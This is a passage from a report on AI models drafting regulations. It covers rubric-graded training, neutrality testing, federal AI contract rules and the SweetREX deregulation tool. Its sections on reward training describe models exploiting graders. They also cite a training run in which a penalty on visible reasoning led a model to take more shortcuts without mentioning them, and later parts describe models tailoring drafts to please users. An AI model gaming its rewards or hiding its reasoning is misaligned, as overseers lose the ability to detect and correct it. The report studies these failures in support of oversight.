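| Infers something the text doesn't state | 35% | Explains why small utilities get longer | Gives them longer, with no reason |
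| Accepts a related idea | 29% | Starts the clock at confirmed discovery | Tells operators to investigate alarms promptly |

The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

Accurate grading did not make the answers better overall. On medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without it, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

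The likely reason is that it's easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Items that rewarded the presence of something carried 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight. After training, the model satisfied more of those items and slightly fewer of the others, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this only as a correlation, and the models they trained were small. But a rubric for a preamble would probably have the same imbalance, because the obvious items are all things to include, such as costs, alternatives, small utilities and replies to comments. An item like "does not mislead the reader about the evidence" is harder to grade and easy to forget.

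Training on rubrics does not always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small model trained on rubrics for following instructions improved its score from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became a third shorter. Those rubrics came from experts, the prompts contained explicit instructions, and the training score had begun to fall by the fourth pass through the data.

Developers have already used such rewards on legal text, though apparently not on regulations. *LegalOne* uses rubrics for indictments, defence pleadings and judgments. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives one point for citing statutes in the right format, and up to one more if an AI grader finds the style "formal, neutral, and objective". A legal model should write in that style, but the style criteria concern emotional and subjective language, so a neutrally worded preamble could earn full marks for style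 while leaving out the study that contradicts it. A correctly formatted citation to the wrong statute could also earn the format point.

### Penalising what a model admits

Google has published an example of what can happen when a penalty falls on the visible sign of a problem. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. A shortcut here means getting the reward without doing the task properly.

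Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty in the first run probably caused the change.

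If the 26 per cent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the model's vocabulary would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The same could happen to a developer who penalises visible bias in draft regulations. Suppose a model's draft refers to "needless burdens on operators" in the preamble, and its text starts a deadline only when a manager signs a finding. A grader that takes off points for loaded language would teach the model to drop "needless". The deadline would still depend on the manager's signature, and the reviewer would have lost the word that might have prompted a closer look at that rule.

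The comparison is imperfect because Google's penalty applied to private reasoning, whereas loaded language in a published preamble is itself a fault, so removing it does some good. But an editor or a program can remove it from drafts after training. The developer can then count loaded phrases without making the count part of the reward, and leave the model's reasoning out of the reward altogether. If the model writes in its reasoning that the official seems to favour operators, a reviewer needs to see that, and a penalty would teach the model not to write it down.

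### Smaller steps

One remedy is to split a draft into parts that someone can check separately. The false credits in the first row of the table suggest starting with items that ask for two things. In about a third of all cases, the grader gave credit for such an item when the draft did only one of them. For example, "Names the office and gives its number" should be two items.

Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped AI graders of every size tell a doctor-approved answer from a deliberately damaged one, and that the smallest graders gained most. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes work in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics did better than using either alone.

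*LegalEvolver* (2026) applies this remedy to legal text. It trains a model to search legal databases and predict the outcome of criminal cases. The model earns rewards for the steps of its research, for output in the right format, and for naming the correct article, charge and prison term. It gets no research reward if it never uses the search tools. The last reward is a check on the other two because it is based on the actual judgments, and a model that had only learned to look diligent would still get the prison term wrong.

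A rule has no such ending. For the leak rule, the model could list the statutory limits, list the kinds of leak, identify who might discover each kind, propose a deadline for each case and then write the text. A lawyer could check the list of limits against the statute and the text against the proposed deadlines. But the deadlines are the policy, and they can be badly chosen even if every other step is correct.

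### Critics and debate

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier research in which AI critics helped people notice flaws in summaries and computer code but also reported flaws that weren't there. Larger models wrote work that was harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

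Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge give correct rewards. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In one of the two conditions, a second model could agree or object before the judge decided. In three of the five combinations of models, this critic raised the judge's score (a balance of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. That improvement is more valuable for training than accepting more right answers, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

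In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without checking it. Further rounds of argument after a single critique added almost nothing, so this remedy takes fairly little compute.

Those results come from problems with definite answers, so they carry over best to objections that a reviewer can confirm. If a critic points out that an operator who ignores a 2:00 alarm gets three extra weeks, a lawyer can check that against the text in a minute. But the lawyer can only agree or disagree with an objection that 24 hours is too long.

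In a full debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. The results for human judges are encouraging:

- In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be chance.
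- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer to policy. People judged factual claims about COVID-19, and debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, whereas advice from a single model did not help.

An agency could use debate for the factual claims in a preamble, such as whether alarms reveal small leaks on older lines. Debate is less suited to questions of value. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied questions with no correct answer. Models that could choose a side tended to defend the one that matched the judge's described views rather than the one they had favoured beforehand. Judges also favoured the model that spoke second. An official who held a debate on whether to choose one hour or 24 might therefore hear a good case for what the official already thought. The transcript could still be useful as a list of arguments, as long as nobody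 used the verdict as a training reward.

### Graders kept out of training

The most general safeguard is to have a second grader mark the work. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the grader used in training and a stronger one from a different model family both mark the model's answers to the same unfamiliar questions every 20 training steps. If the first grader's marks increasingly exceed the second's, the model is learning to exploit its grader. The paper's remedy is to hide a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never trains on the same version twice. This makes any particular item harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

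*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in the rubric before training begins. An agency could do something similar by asking a model for the worst leak rule that would still get full marks. The model would probably include the definition that requires a manager's signature, and someone could then add a rubric item to exclude it.

It would also help to test whether the outside marks show when a model is exploiting its grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant a known bias in an AI grader and watch for when the model in training begins to exploit it. A developer could give a grader a hidden bias toward long preambles and see how soon the outside marks reveal that the model is exploiting it.

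Running outside graders throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign that uses only the model itself. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric asks for, this likelihood gets closer to the likelihood with the rubric. When the two stop getting closer, it's time to consider stopping training. This measure of closeness had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the outside graders' marks, and peaked within 100 training steps of them.

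None of these checks was tested on legal or policy text. The first two also depend on what the outside graders see. Outside graders who use the same rubric as the training grader will catch its false credits, but they will miss whatever the rubric leaves out, as the 85.8 per cent preference showed. For a drafting model, some of the outside graders should be lawyers and pipeline staff who have never seen the rubric and are asked only which draft they would rather work with.

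Their marks can also become less reliable when they are used to choose a model. If a developer trains 16 versions and releases the one that those lawyers like best, the developer is again selecting on an imperfect score, and part of the winner's lead will come from luck or superficial appeal. A second group that has seen none of the versions should mark the winner before anyone quotes its score.

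## How can a drafting model be tested for neutrality?

Even graders kept out of training have their own preferences, and a model chosen to please them would write worse drafts for officials who disagree with them. Agencies work for presidents of both parties, so a drafting model has to serve officials who want opposite things.

### Three meanings of neutrality

People who ask for a neutral drafting model may want equal service, restraint or disclosure. Equal service means the model drafts as well for an official who wants to loosen a duty as for one who wants to tighten it. Restraint means it adds no policy preference on points the official's instructions don't cover. Disclosure means it tells the official what choices it made. A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, a model that fills in every missing deadline with one hour and points this out each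 time discloses its choice but shows no restraint.

A tester can measure equal service without having a view on pipelines, by judging only how well each draft carries out its own instruction. Nobody can define a neutral leak rule without such a view. The midpoint between one hour and 72 is 36½ hours, but if a trade association asks for two weeks, the midpoint moves to about a week. Having no rule isn't neutral either, because it leaves the risk with the people who live near the pipe. Copying the existing rule adopts the preferences of whoever wrote it.

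### A paired test

To test equal service, someone asks the model for two opposed drafts and compares them. For a duty to report small leaks within 24 hours, the test could work like this:

1. Write two instructions that differ only in direction. One asks for a rule that cuts the limit to 12 hours, and the other for a rule that extends it to 48.
2. Give the model the same statute and the same evidence both times.
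3. Replace the deadlines in the binding text with blanks, so that graders can judge the definitions and instructions without knowing which way the rule goes.
4. Recruit graders who personally favour tighter rules and an equal number who favour looser ones. Have them score each draft's craft, in random order.
5. Show them the preambles, which will give away the direction, and have them score the caveats and the strength of the justification.
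6. Record which draft in each pair scores higher.

Caveats need a separate score because they can weaken one side's draft even when the drafting has no visible fault. If the preamble to the 48-hour rule includes five caveats that critics expect more accidents, and the preamble to the 12-hour rule includes no caveats, the 48-hour rule will be harder to defend in court.

Even a neutral model can justify one deadline more convincingly than another. If the evidence favours short deadlines, an honest preamble for 12 hours will be more convincing. The tester can distinguish this from bias by inventing two evidence files, one in which late reports cause most of the harm and one in which false alarms do. A neutral model should write the stronger preamble for the short deadline when given the first file, and for the longer deadline when given the second.

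The choice of subjects also affects the result. Progressives often want tighter pollution rules, while conservatives often want tighter checks on who receives benefits. If every pair concerned pollution, a model that was simply better at adding duties than at removing them would look left-wing.

With 200 pairs, suppose the tightening draft wins 120 and the loosening draft 80. If the model served both sides equally, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the standard error of the winning share would be

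√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

The observed share of 0.60 is 0.10 above even, or 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 tests. A share of 0.55 would be only 1.4 standard errors above even, which could easily be luck, and a tester would need 800 pairs to rule out luck with the same confidence. Even a 100–100 result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.57.

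This calculation treats the pairs as independent. If the 200 pairs were ten variations on each of 20 duties, and results for the same duty had a correlation of 0.3, they would contain only as much information as 54 independent pairs. The 60–40 split would then be about 1.5 standard errors from even. It is therefore better to use a different duty for each pair.

The tester should also report scores separately for graders who want looser rules and graders who want tighter ones. If each group prefers the drafts it agrees with, the scores reflect the graders' views more than the model's drafting. If both groups find the drafts that loosen rules weaker, the model is the more likely cause.

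### A silence test

Restraint needs a different test, in which the official's instruction leaves something out. The instruction could be "Draft a rule on how pipeline operators report leaks too small to count as incidents", with no deadline, exemption for small operators or penalty. The tester runs it 200 times, each in a new conversation, and compares the model's additions with 20 past rules on similar subjects. The figures here are invented.

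| Left out of the instruction | In the model's 200 drafts | In 20 past rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 24 hours or less in 170, longer in 20, left for the official in 10 | 24 hours or less in 9 |
| Small-operator exemption | None in 184, an exemption in 6, left for the official in 10 | An exemption in 8 |
| Penalty | A specific fine in 60, a reference to the statute in 130, left for the official in 10 | A reference to the statute in all 20 |

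This model is stricter than past practice in all three rows. It writes a deadline of 24 hours or less 85 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent in the past rules. Twenty rules are a small sample, but even with a 22-point margin of error, the 40-point gap is too wide to be due to chance. The fines may also be unlawful, since Congress usually sets the maximum penalty in the statute.

Past practice is only a reference point, because earlier officials had policies too. The best result in each row is the ten drafts that left the choice to the official. The same test can measure disclosure if the tester asks the model to list the choices it made and counts how often the list includes the three known gaps.

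A model's defaults matter most when changing them takes effort. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA* reports that staff who used DOGE's SweetREX tool had to justify in writing any disagreement with its suggestions. An official in that position might keep a model's default 24-hour deadline even though nobody had chosen it.

The closest published equivalent of a silence test, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), covers general writing. It combines 3,916 templates from real requests, such as "write a blog about", with neutral, positive and negative wordings of 212 political issues, for a total of 2.49 million prompts. Given the neutral wording, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini took the same stance at least half the time on 180 of the issues, and on 111 of those the stance was for or against. Some of these stances are welcome, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crime or hateful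 ideologies, but at least 86 of the 111 are on other issues.

Röttger and colleagues also found that a strong default was harder to override with instructions, so a model that lacks restraint may also serve users unequally. The eight models they tested had very similar biases, so an agency could not have avoided the problem by switching between them. But those models date from 2024, and newer work suggests that the prompts caused part of the effect.

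*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared fill-in-the-blank prompts like these with more natural ones that a model had written from real examples. Three AI judges rated each response from −2 to 2, where zero is neutral and the ends are the two sides of an issue. Across 18 settings with supposedly neutral prompts, GPT 5.4 mini's responses averaged 0.48 points from neutral with the templates and 0.07 with the natural prompts.

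When asked to write about climate change, the model leaned towards urgency by 1.56 points with templates and 0.06 with natural prompts. The template referred to "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model apparently took as a claim that the problem was severe. The official's original request for "prompt word of leaks" has the same flaw, because "prompt" already favours a short deadline. A tester should therefore word the instruction in 20 or 30 ways and check whether the defaults change.

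### The companies' own tests

Anthropic published a paired test of political bias in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, in which opposing sides ask for similar help. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, reviews of evidence and jokes. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether both sides got equally good help, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

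| Model | Score for even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Since AI graders tend to favour their own writing, Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet about even-handedness on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85 per cent. The models were more consistent than the humans, but they may miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes judged a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked. That would be a serious failure in a drafting model, because one official who asked for a preamble would get it and another would get only a remark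 that the issue is complex.

The test also used settings that an agency might not have. Claude ran with the standing instructions from Anthropic's public chat service, which include directions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make a substantial difference, and that customers who build their own tools can replace them. So an agency can't tell from the 94 per cent score how Sonnet would behave inside its drafting software.

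The caveat figures also don't show whether one side got more caveats than the other. Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers and Sonnet in 35 per cent, but these percentages combine both sides. Anthropic lists other limits, including a focus on US politics and on single replies to short prompts, and concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with about 500 questions, made by wording 100 topics in five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models, the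 worst of which were o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107). Angrily liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity the most.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If, for example, one response in 200 were political, up to 2 per cent of political responses could show bias under the same estimate. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI's talk of objectivity doesn't match what its paper measures.

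Some of what the paper measures would be the wrong target for a drafting model. OpenAI lists mirroring and amplifying a user's politics as a fault in a chatbot, but an official who has decided on a 48-hour deadline needs a preamble that argues for it. A model trained to score well on this test might write a hesitant preamble for every official. It would treat them equally, but a court could still strike down their rules.

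### Do political leanings carry over into drafts?

The simplest way to test a model for neutrality is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Most studies place language models left of centre, though results vary. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and its baseline GPT model landed firmly in the left-libertarian quarter. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models gave much the same answers whether or not they were told to answer as centrists, and landed close to the centre of the chart.

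Other methods mostly point the same way:

- *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models predict votes and compared the predictions with real ones. The models were left-leaning or centrist, with a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties.
- Lucau and Voicu cite a study of 43 models in which 76 per cent preferred the Democrats in the 2024 US presidential race.
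- Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-wing slant in models' answers. Many of the models could be prompted to be more neutral.

None of this shows what a model will do when it drafts a rule. Röttger and colleagues point to earlier evidence that a model's multiple-choice answers often don't match the views in its longer writing. On 20 issues where they had polling data, they found the longer writing much closer to Democratic voters' opinions than to Republican voters'. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites a comparison with the language of members of Congress, in which AI-generated text was more like the Democrats'.

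Chalkidis offers newer evidence that comes close to a paired test. When users wanted a text in favour of more immigration, GPT 5.4 mini's writing scored 1.82 out of 2 for that side. When they wanted the opposite, it scored 0.85. On climate change, the scores were 1.98 for texts that called for urgent action and 1.00 for texts that played the problem down. These results are for the natural prompts, which another model wrote under instructions to make the two sides equally forceful.

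Chalkidis treats the writing tasks mainly as a measure of obedience, and the facts may justify hedging a text that plays down climate change. Views on immigration levels depend more on values, so the gap on that subject is harder to excuse. The gaps also don't show a uniform left-wing lean. Requests for a text sceptical of AI scored 1.74, and requests for an enthusiastic one scored 1.38. An agency can't correct such gaps with one general instruction to be more conservative, because their size and direction depend on the subject.

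Based on their test of explanatory memoranda for Romanian bills, Lucau and Voicu argue that the main risk is a model that doesn't know the political background and invents plausible reasons, rather than one with a stable ideology. But they didn't measure whether the memoranda were politically slanted, and a slanted memorandum could have scored well if the official text had the same slant. Their paper also cites an experiment with more than 19,000 people in which models were more persuasive when arguing for Democratic positions, which suggests that the strength of a justification is worth testing.

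A model's leanings are most likely to affect a draft where the model has a choice, such as how long a small utility gets to report a minor leak or how forcefully the preamble defends the official's answer. Training may also change these leanings. *Innocuous-Seeming Data* studies how training on apparently harmless material can shift a model's ideology, so an agency that trains a model on its own past rules should repeat the tests afterwards.

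### Federal purchasing rules

US agencies already have to consider neutrality when they buy a language model. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying it, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which repeats the order's two principles. Models must be truthful and admit uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

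That exception resembles disclosure. The guidance also comes close to equal service, because its examples of what an agency may ask a seller to report include tests with pairs of political prompts. But the only items an agency must request are the seller's acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. The guidance sets no passing score, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

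In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that companies test their own products and that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's main example is xAI's Grok. Civil society groups had complained about its output on South Africa and the Holocaust, but the government kept expanding its use.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, tried to turn the principles into a standard clause. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, banned responses slanted towards "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". Under the draft, the government could test a model with benchmarks it did not have to disclose and suspend a model that had problems. If it terminated a contract for breaking the principles,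 it could charge the contractor for removing the model.

Keeping the benchmarks secret stops companies from training their models to pass them. But it also stops outsiders from checking whether the benchmarks are neutral, and the only "dogma" the draft named is one the administration opposes. In April, civil liberties groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected in joint comments (EFF, 2026) that the administration was using its purchasing power to influence how companies develop AI.

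GSA's second draft, published in June, dropped the reference to diversity but kept the principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also required the government to give a contractor written notice, a basis for the finding and a chance to fix the problem before charging for removal. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, some about the principles.

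The final version of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that most of the language about unbiased principles is gone. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, and the law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

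*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that several critics welcomed the changes. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the cuts reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration could still use the broad wording to push companies towards its own agenda, though with less room than before.

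The clause also fits drafting poorly. Few people would call a 24-hour deadline ideological content, even if the model chose it 170 times out of 200 and the official never asked for it. A test for partisan language alone would miss that preference.

*FAR from the APA*, which predates the final clause, argues that agencies usually buy AI under rules for commercial products. Those rules make it hard to demand more information than other customers get, including how a company trained its model. The article recommends slower, negotiated contracts for AI used in rulemaking. Paired and silence tests partly avoid this problem because an agency can run both on the finished tool without seeing any training data.

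## How could hidden advocacy in a draft be found?

A test for partisan language can miss a preference that nobody would call partisan, such as one for a definition that gives pipeline operators an extra day to report a leak. If the responsible official didn't choose that definition and doesn't know about it, the draft contains hidden advocacy. A paired test may miss it too, because a model could draft equally well for both sides and still write the same definition into every rule.

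### Where a slant can come from

A reviewer needs to know the possible sources because each one leaves evidence in a different place. The table applies five of them to the leak rule, with invented examples.

| Source | What might happen to the leak rule | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from other officials | A standing prompt, which the responsible official has never seen, tells the model to prefer the cheapest duty | The prompt |
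| The model's tendency to please its user | The official mentions that operators complain a lot, and the deadline grows from 24 hours to 72 | Drafts made with and without that remark |
| Slanted training text | The model copies definitions from industry manuals, because residents' groups rarely write any | The model's habits across many drafts |
| The developer's commercial interest | The rule requires operators to buy AI leak detection, which the developer sells | A list of who gains from each clause |
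| A preference someone trained in on purpose | The model weakens duties only when a rule affects one company | The model itself |

Several of these can affect the same draft. For example, a model given slanted instructions may exaggerate the slant to please the user. There seems to be no public case of a developer's commercial interest or a planted preference shaping a regulation, but one set of instructions from officials is now public.

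### SweetREX

In 2025 DOGE offered the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) a tool called SweetREX, which recommends whether to keep, delete or partly delete each section of the department's regulations. Its main developer, Christopher Sweet, had recently been a third-year university student. He told staff from several agencies that it ran mostly on Google's Gemini, according to a Wired report quoted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. The legal group Democracy Forward later obtained HUD's documents on the tool through freedom of information requests.

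Those papers, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), include the instructions for staff. SweetREX puts each section in a row of a spreadsheet and gives a finding on whether a statute requires it. Staff then agree or disagree, starting from the position that the proposed eliminations are "the default case". How much work they have to do depends on their answer:

| SweetREX's finding | Reviewer's answer | Work for the reviewer |
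|---|---|---|
| No statute requires the section | Agree, so delete it | Almost none |
| No statute requires the section | Disagree, so keep it | Write three or four sentences, then look for parts to delete |
| A statute requires the section | Agree, so keep it | Look for parts to delete |
| A statute requires the section | Disagree, so delete it | Write about one sentence |

A reviewer could accept 100 deletions with 100 menu selections, but would have to write 300 to 400 sentences to reverse them. A reviewer who is unsure or short of time will be tempted to delete. Langmack (2025) emailed an early version of these instructions to a HUD colleague, along with eleven spreadsheets of the department's regulations. In that version, reviewers are asked for written reasons only when they disagree. In another version, they are also asked to explain themselves if they accept a recommendation but not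 SweetREX's reason for it.

The software uses these explanations in the spreadsheet to draft the proposed rule. When a reviewer simply agrees, the only reason on file for the preamble is the one SweetREX generated.

The question at the top of the column also favours deletion. Congress often lets an agency fill in details without requiring any particular one, so a section can be lawful and useful even though no statute requires it. Under HUD's instructions, such a section starts out marked for deletion.

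SweetREX also had nine criteria, all grounds for deletion. Four concern legal or constitutional authority, one covers redundant text and another race-based classifications. The other three are policy judgments about costs to private parties, obstacles to innovation and burdens on small businesses. The cost criterion covers only significant costs that appear to outweigh the public benefits, though Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) describes the tool more broadly as targeting rules that imposed costs on private enterprises. No criterion directly addresses what tenants or borrowers would lose.

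The tool's effect is unclear. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, summarising a Washington Post report from July 2025, says DOGE claimed in slides that the tool had been used to make decisions on 1,083 HUD sections in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day. Three HUD employees confirmed that the tool had been used recently, and one said it had made several errors. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, DOGE reportedly used SweetREX to write all the deregulatory text at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

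A source familiar with the papers told FedScoop that neither they nor the Federal Register would show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on SweetREX's advice. HUD's public inventory of AI uses omits the tool, and Public Citizen notes that the department has not commented on whether it was deployed. The completed spreadsheets would be the best evidence, because they would show how often staff overruled a recommendation and how many of those decisions survived legal review.

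### When a default counts as hidden

The administration's preference for fewer regulations is not hidden advocacy, because it was stated openly. President Trump ordered agencies to look for rules to remove, and HUD's staff could read the default in their instructions. Officials are entitled to choose a policy, and a model that follows it is working as intended.

The default becomes hidden when the person responsible for the final rule doesn't know about it. Suppose HUD's Secretary signs a rule deleting 1,000 sections, with a preamble stating that staff examined each one and found it unnecessary. If staff had accepted 900 of the deletions without writing anything, the Secretary would be relying on a review whose result depended heavily on the form's layout. The preamble would also mislead commenters and judges.

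Outsiders would also lack part of the prompt. HUD released a slide about "8k+ Words of Prompt Engineering" that shows the nine criteria, but withheld other parts of the slide under an exemption that protects internal deliberations. It also withheld the contents of a slide titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". Outsiders can therefore see which criteria SweetREX applied, but not how strictly it applied them.

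HUD could measure the default's effect by giving half the reviewers the existing form and the other half a revised one. The revised form would make keeping a section the default and require equally long reasons for either answer. If the first group deleted 70 per cent of sections and the second 40 per cent, the form would account for 30 percentage points of the deletions.

A similar experiment could test whether the model is following the officials' instructions or tailoring its answers to what they hope to hear. FedScoop's source worried that SweetREX would give a deregulatory answer because its users wanted one. To check, someone could tell the model that the department hopes to keep its rules, then run the same sections again. The recommendations might reasonably change, but the findings on what each statute requires should not.

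### Three small changes to the leak rule

Deleting a section at least leaves a visible gap. A slant in new text can be harder to see. In this invented case, an official asks for a rule that gives operators 24 hours from discovery to report a small leak and exempts utilities with fewer than five employees. The model returns this:

> An operator with 50 or more employees must report a leak within 24 hours of confirmed discovery. Discovery is confirmed when a crew has inspected the site.

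The draft keeps the 24-hour deadline but counts it from "confirmed discovery" instead of "discovery". The real US rule also uses "confirmed discovery", but its definition lets a preliminary evaluation start the 24 hours. In the draft, they start only when a crew is on site, so an operator with an alarm at 2:00 and a crew there at 11:00 gains nine hours, and one that never sends a crew has no deadline. A hurried reader might approve the draft because the deadline is still 24 hours, and a lawyer might welcome the new phrase because it matches the real rule.

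The exemption has also grown. If 60 of 1,000 operators have fewer than five employees and 700 have fewer than 50, it now covers 70 per cent of operators instead of 6 per cent.

The last change is in the preamble, which cites a study showing that false alarms slow emergency crews but omits another showing that late reports delayed evacuations. Nothing in the text points to the missing study, so a reviewer would have to already know about it or search the evidence again to find it. Such omissions could also happen in SweetREX's process, where the software groups the public's arguments after the comment period and staff select the ones they want in the final rule.

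Each change has an innocent explanation. The model may have borrowed a familiar phrase, confused two common thresholds and shortened a long preamble. If every change were an accident, equally likely to help operators or residents, all three would help operators one time in eight. Ten such changes would all help operators about one time in a thousand. A reviewer who records which side every unrequested change helps, across many drafts, will learn more than one who guesses at the motive behind a single phrase.

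### Bills copied from interest groups

People wrote hidden advocacy into law long before language models existed. Interest groups draft "model bills" and give them to friendly legislators, who may introduce them without naming the author. The title of one model bill, the Asbestos Transparency Act, suggested openness, but the bill made it harder for people with asbestos-related illnesses to win compensation.

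In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published an investigation into how often legislators copied model legislation. They used a computer program to compare nearly a million bills with known model texts for shared wording. Over eight years, legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of them had become law.

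Text matching worked because the groups sent the same wording to many states. A match shows where a passage came from, but not whether the passage is bad or whether its origin was hidden. Some organisations publish model laws openly so that states will have consistent rules, and a sponsor may know who wrote a bill.

An agency could compare an AI draft in the same way with the letters, reports and proposed wording it has received from outside groups. A long shared passage would be worth asking about. But a language model can completely reword a lobbyist's definition and keep its effect, so finding no match would be only weak evidence that the draft contains no hidden advocacy.

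Comparing duties would be harder to evade. A program could list the draft's duties, as it would when searching for conflicts, then look for the same combination of deadlines and exceptions in an interest group's papers. This would catch a rewritten crew-inspection clause. It would also flag many harmless clauses, since trade associations often ask for things that a sensible official would choose anyway.

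### What a slanted assistant does to the writer

An official who edits a slanted draft might be expected to notice and correct it. Experiments with writing assistants suggest that many people don't.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set it to argue one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that side as people who wrote alone, and the effect was equally strong in the other direction.

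Their opinions also moved, but by less. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone.

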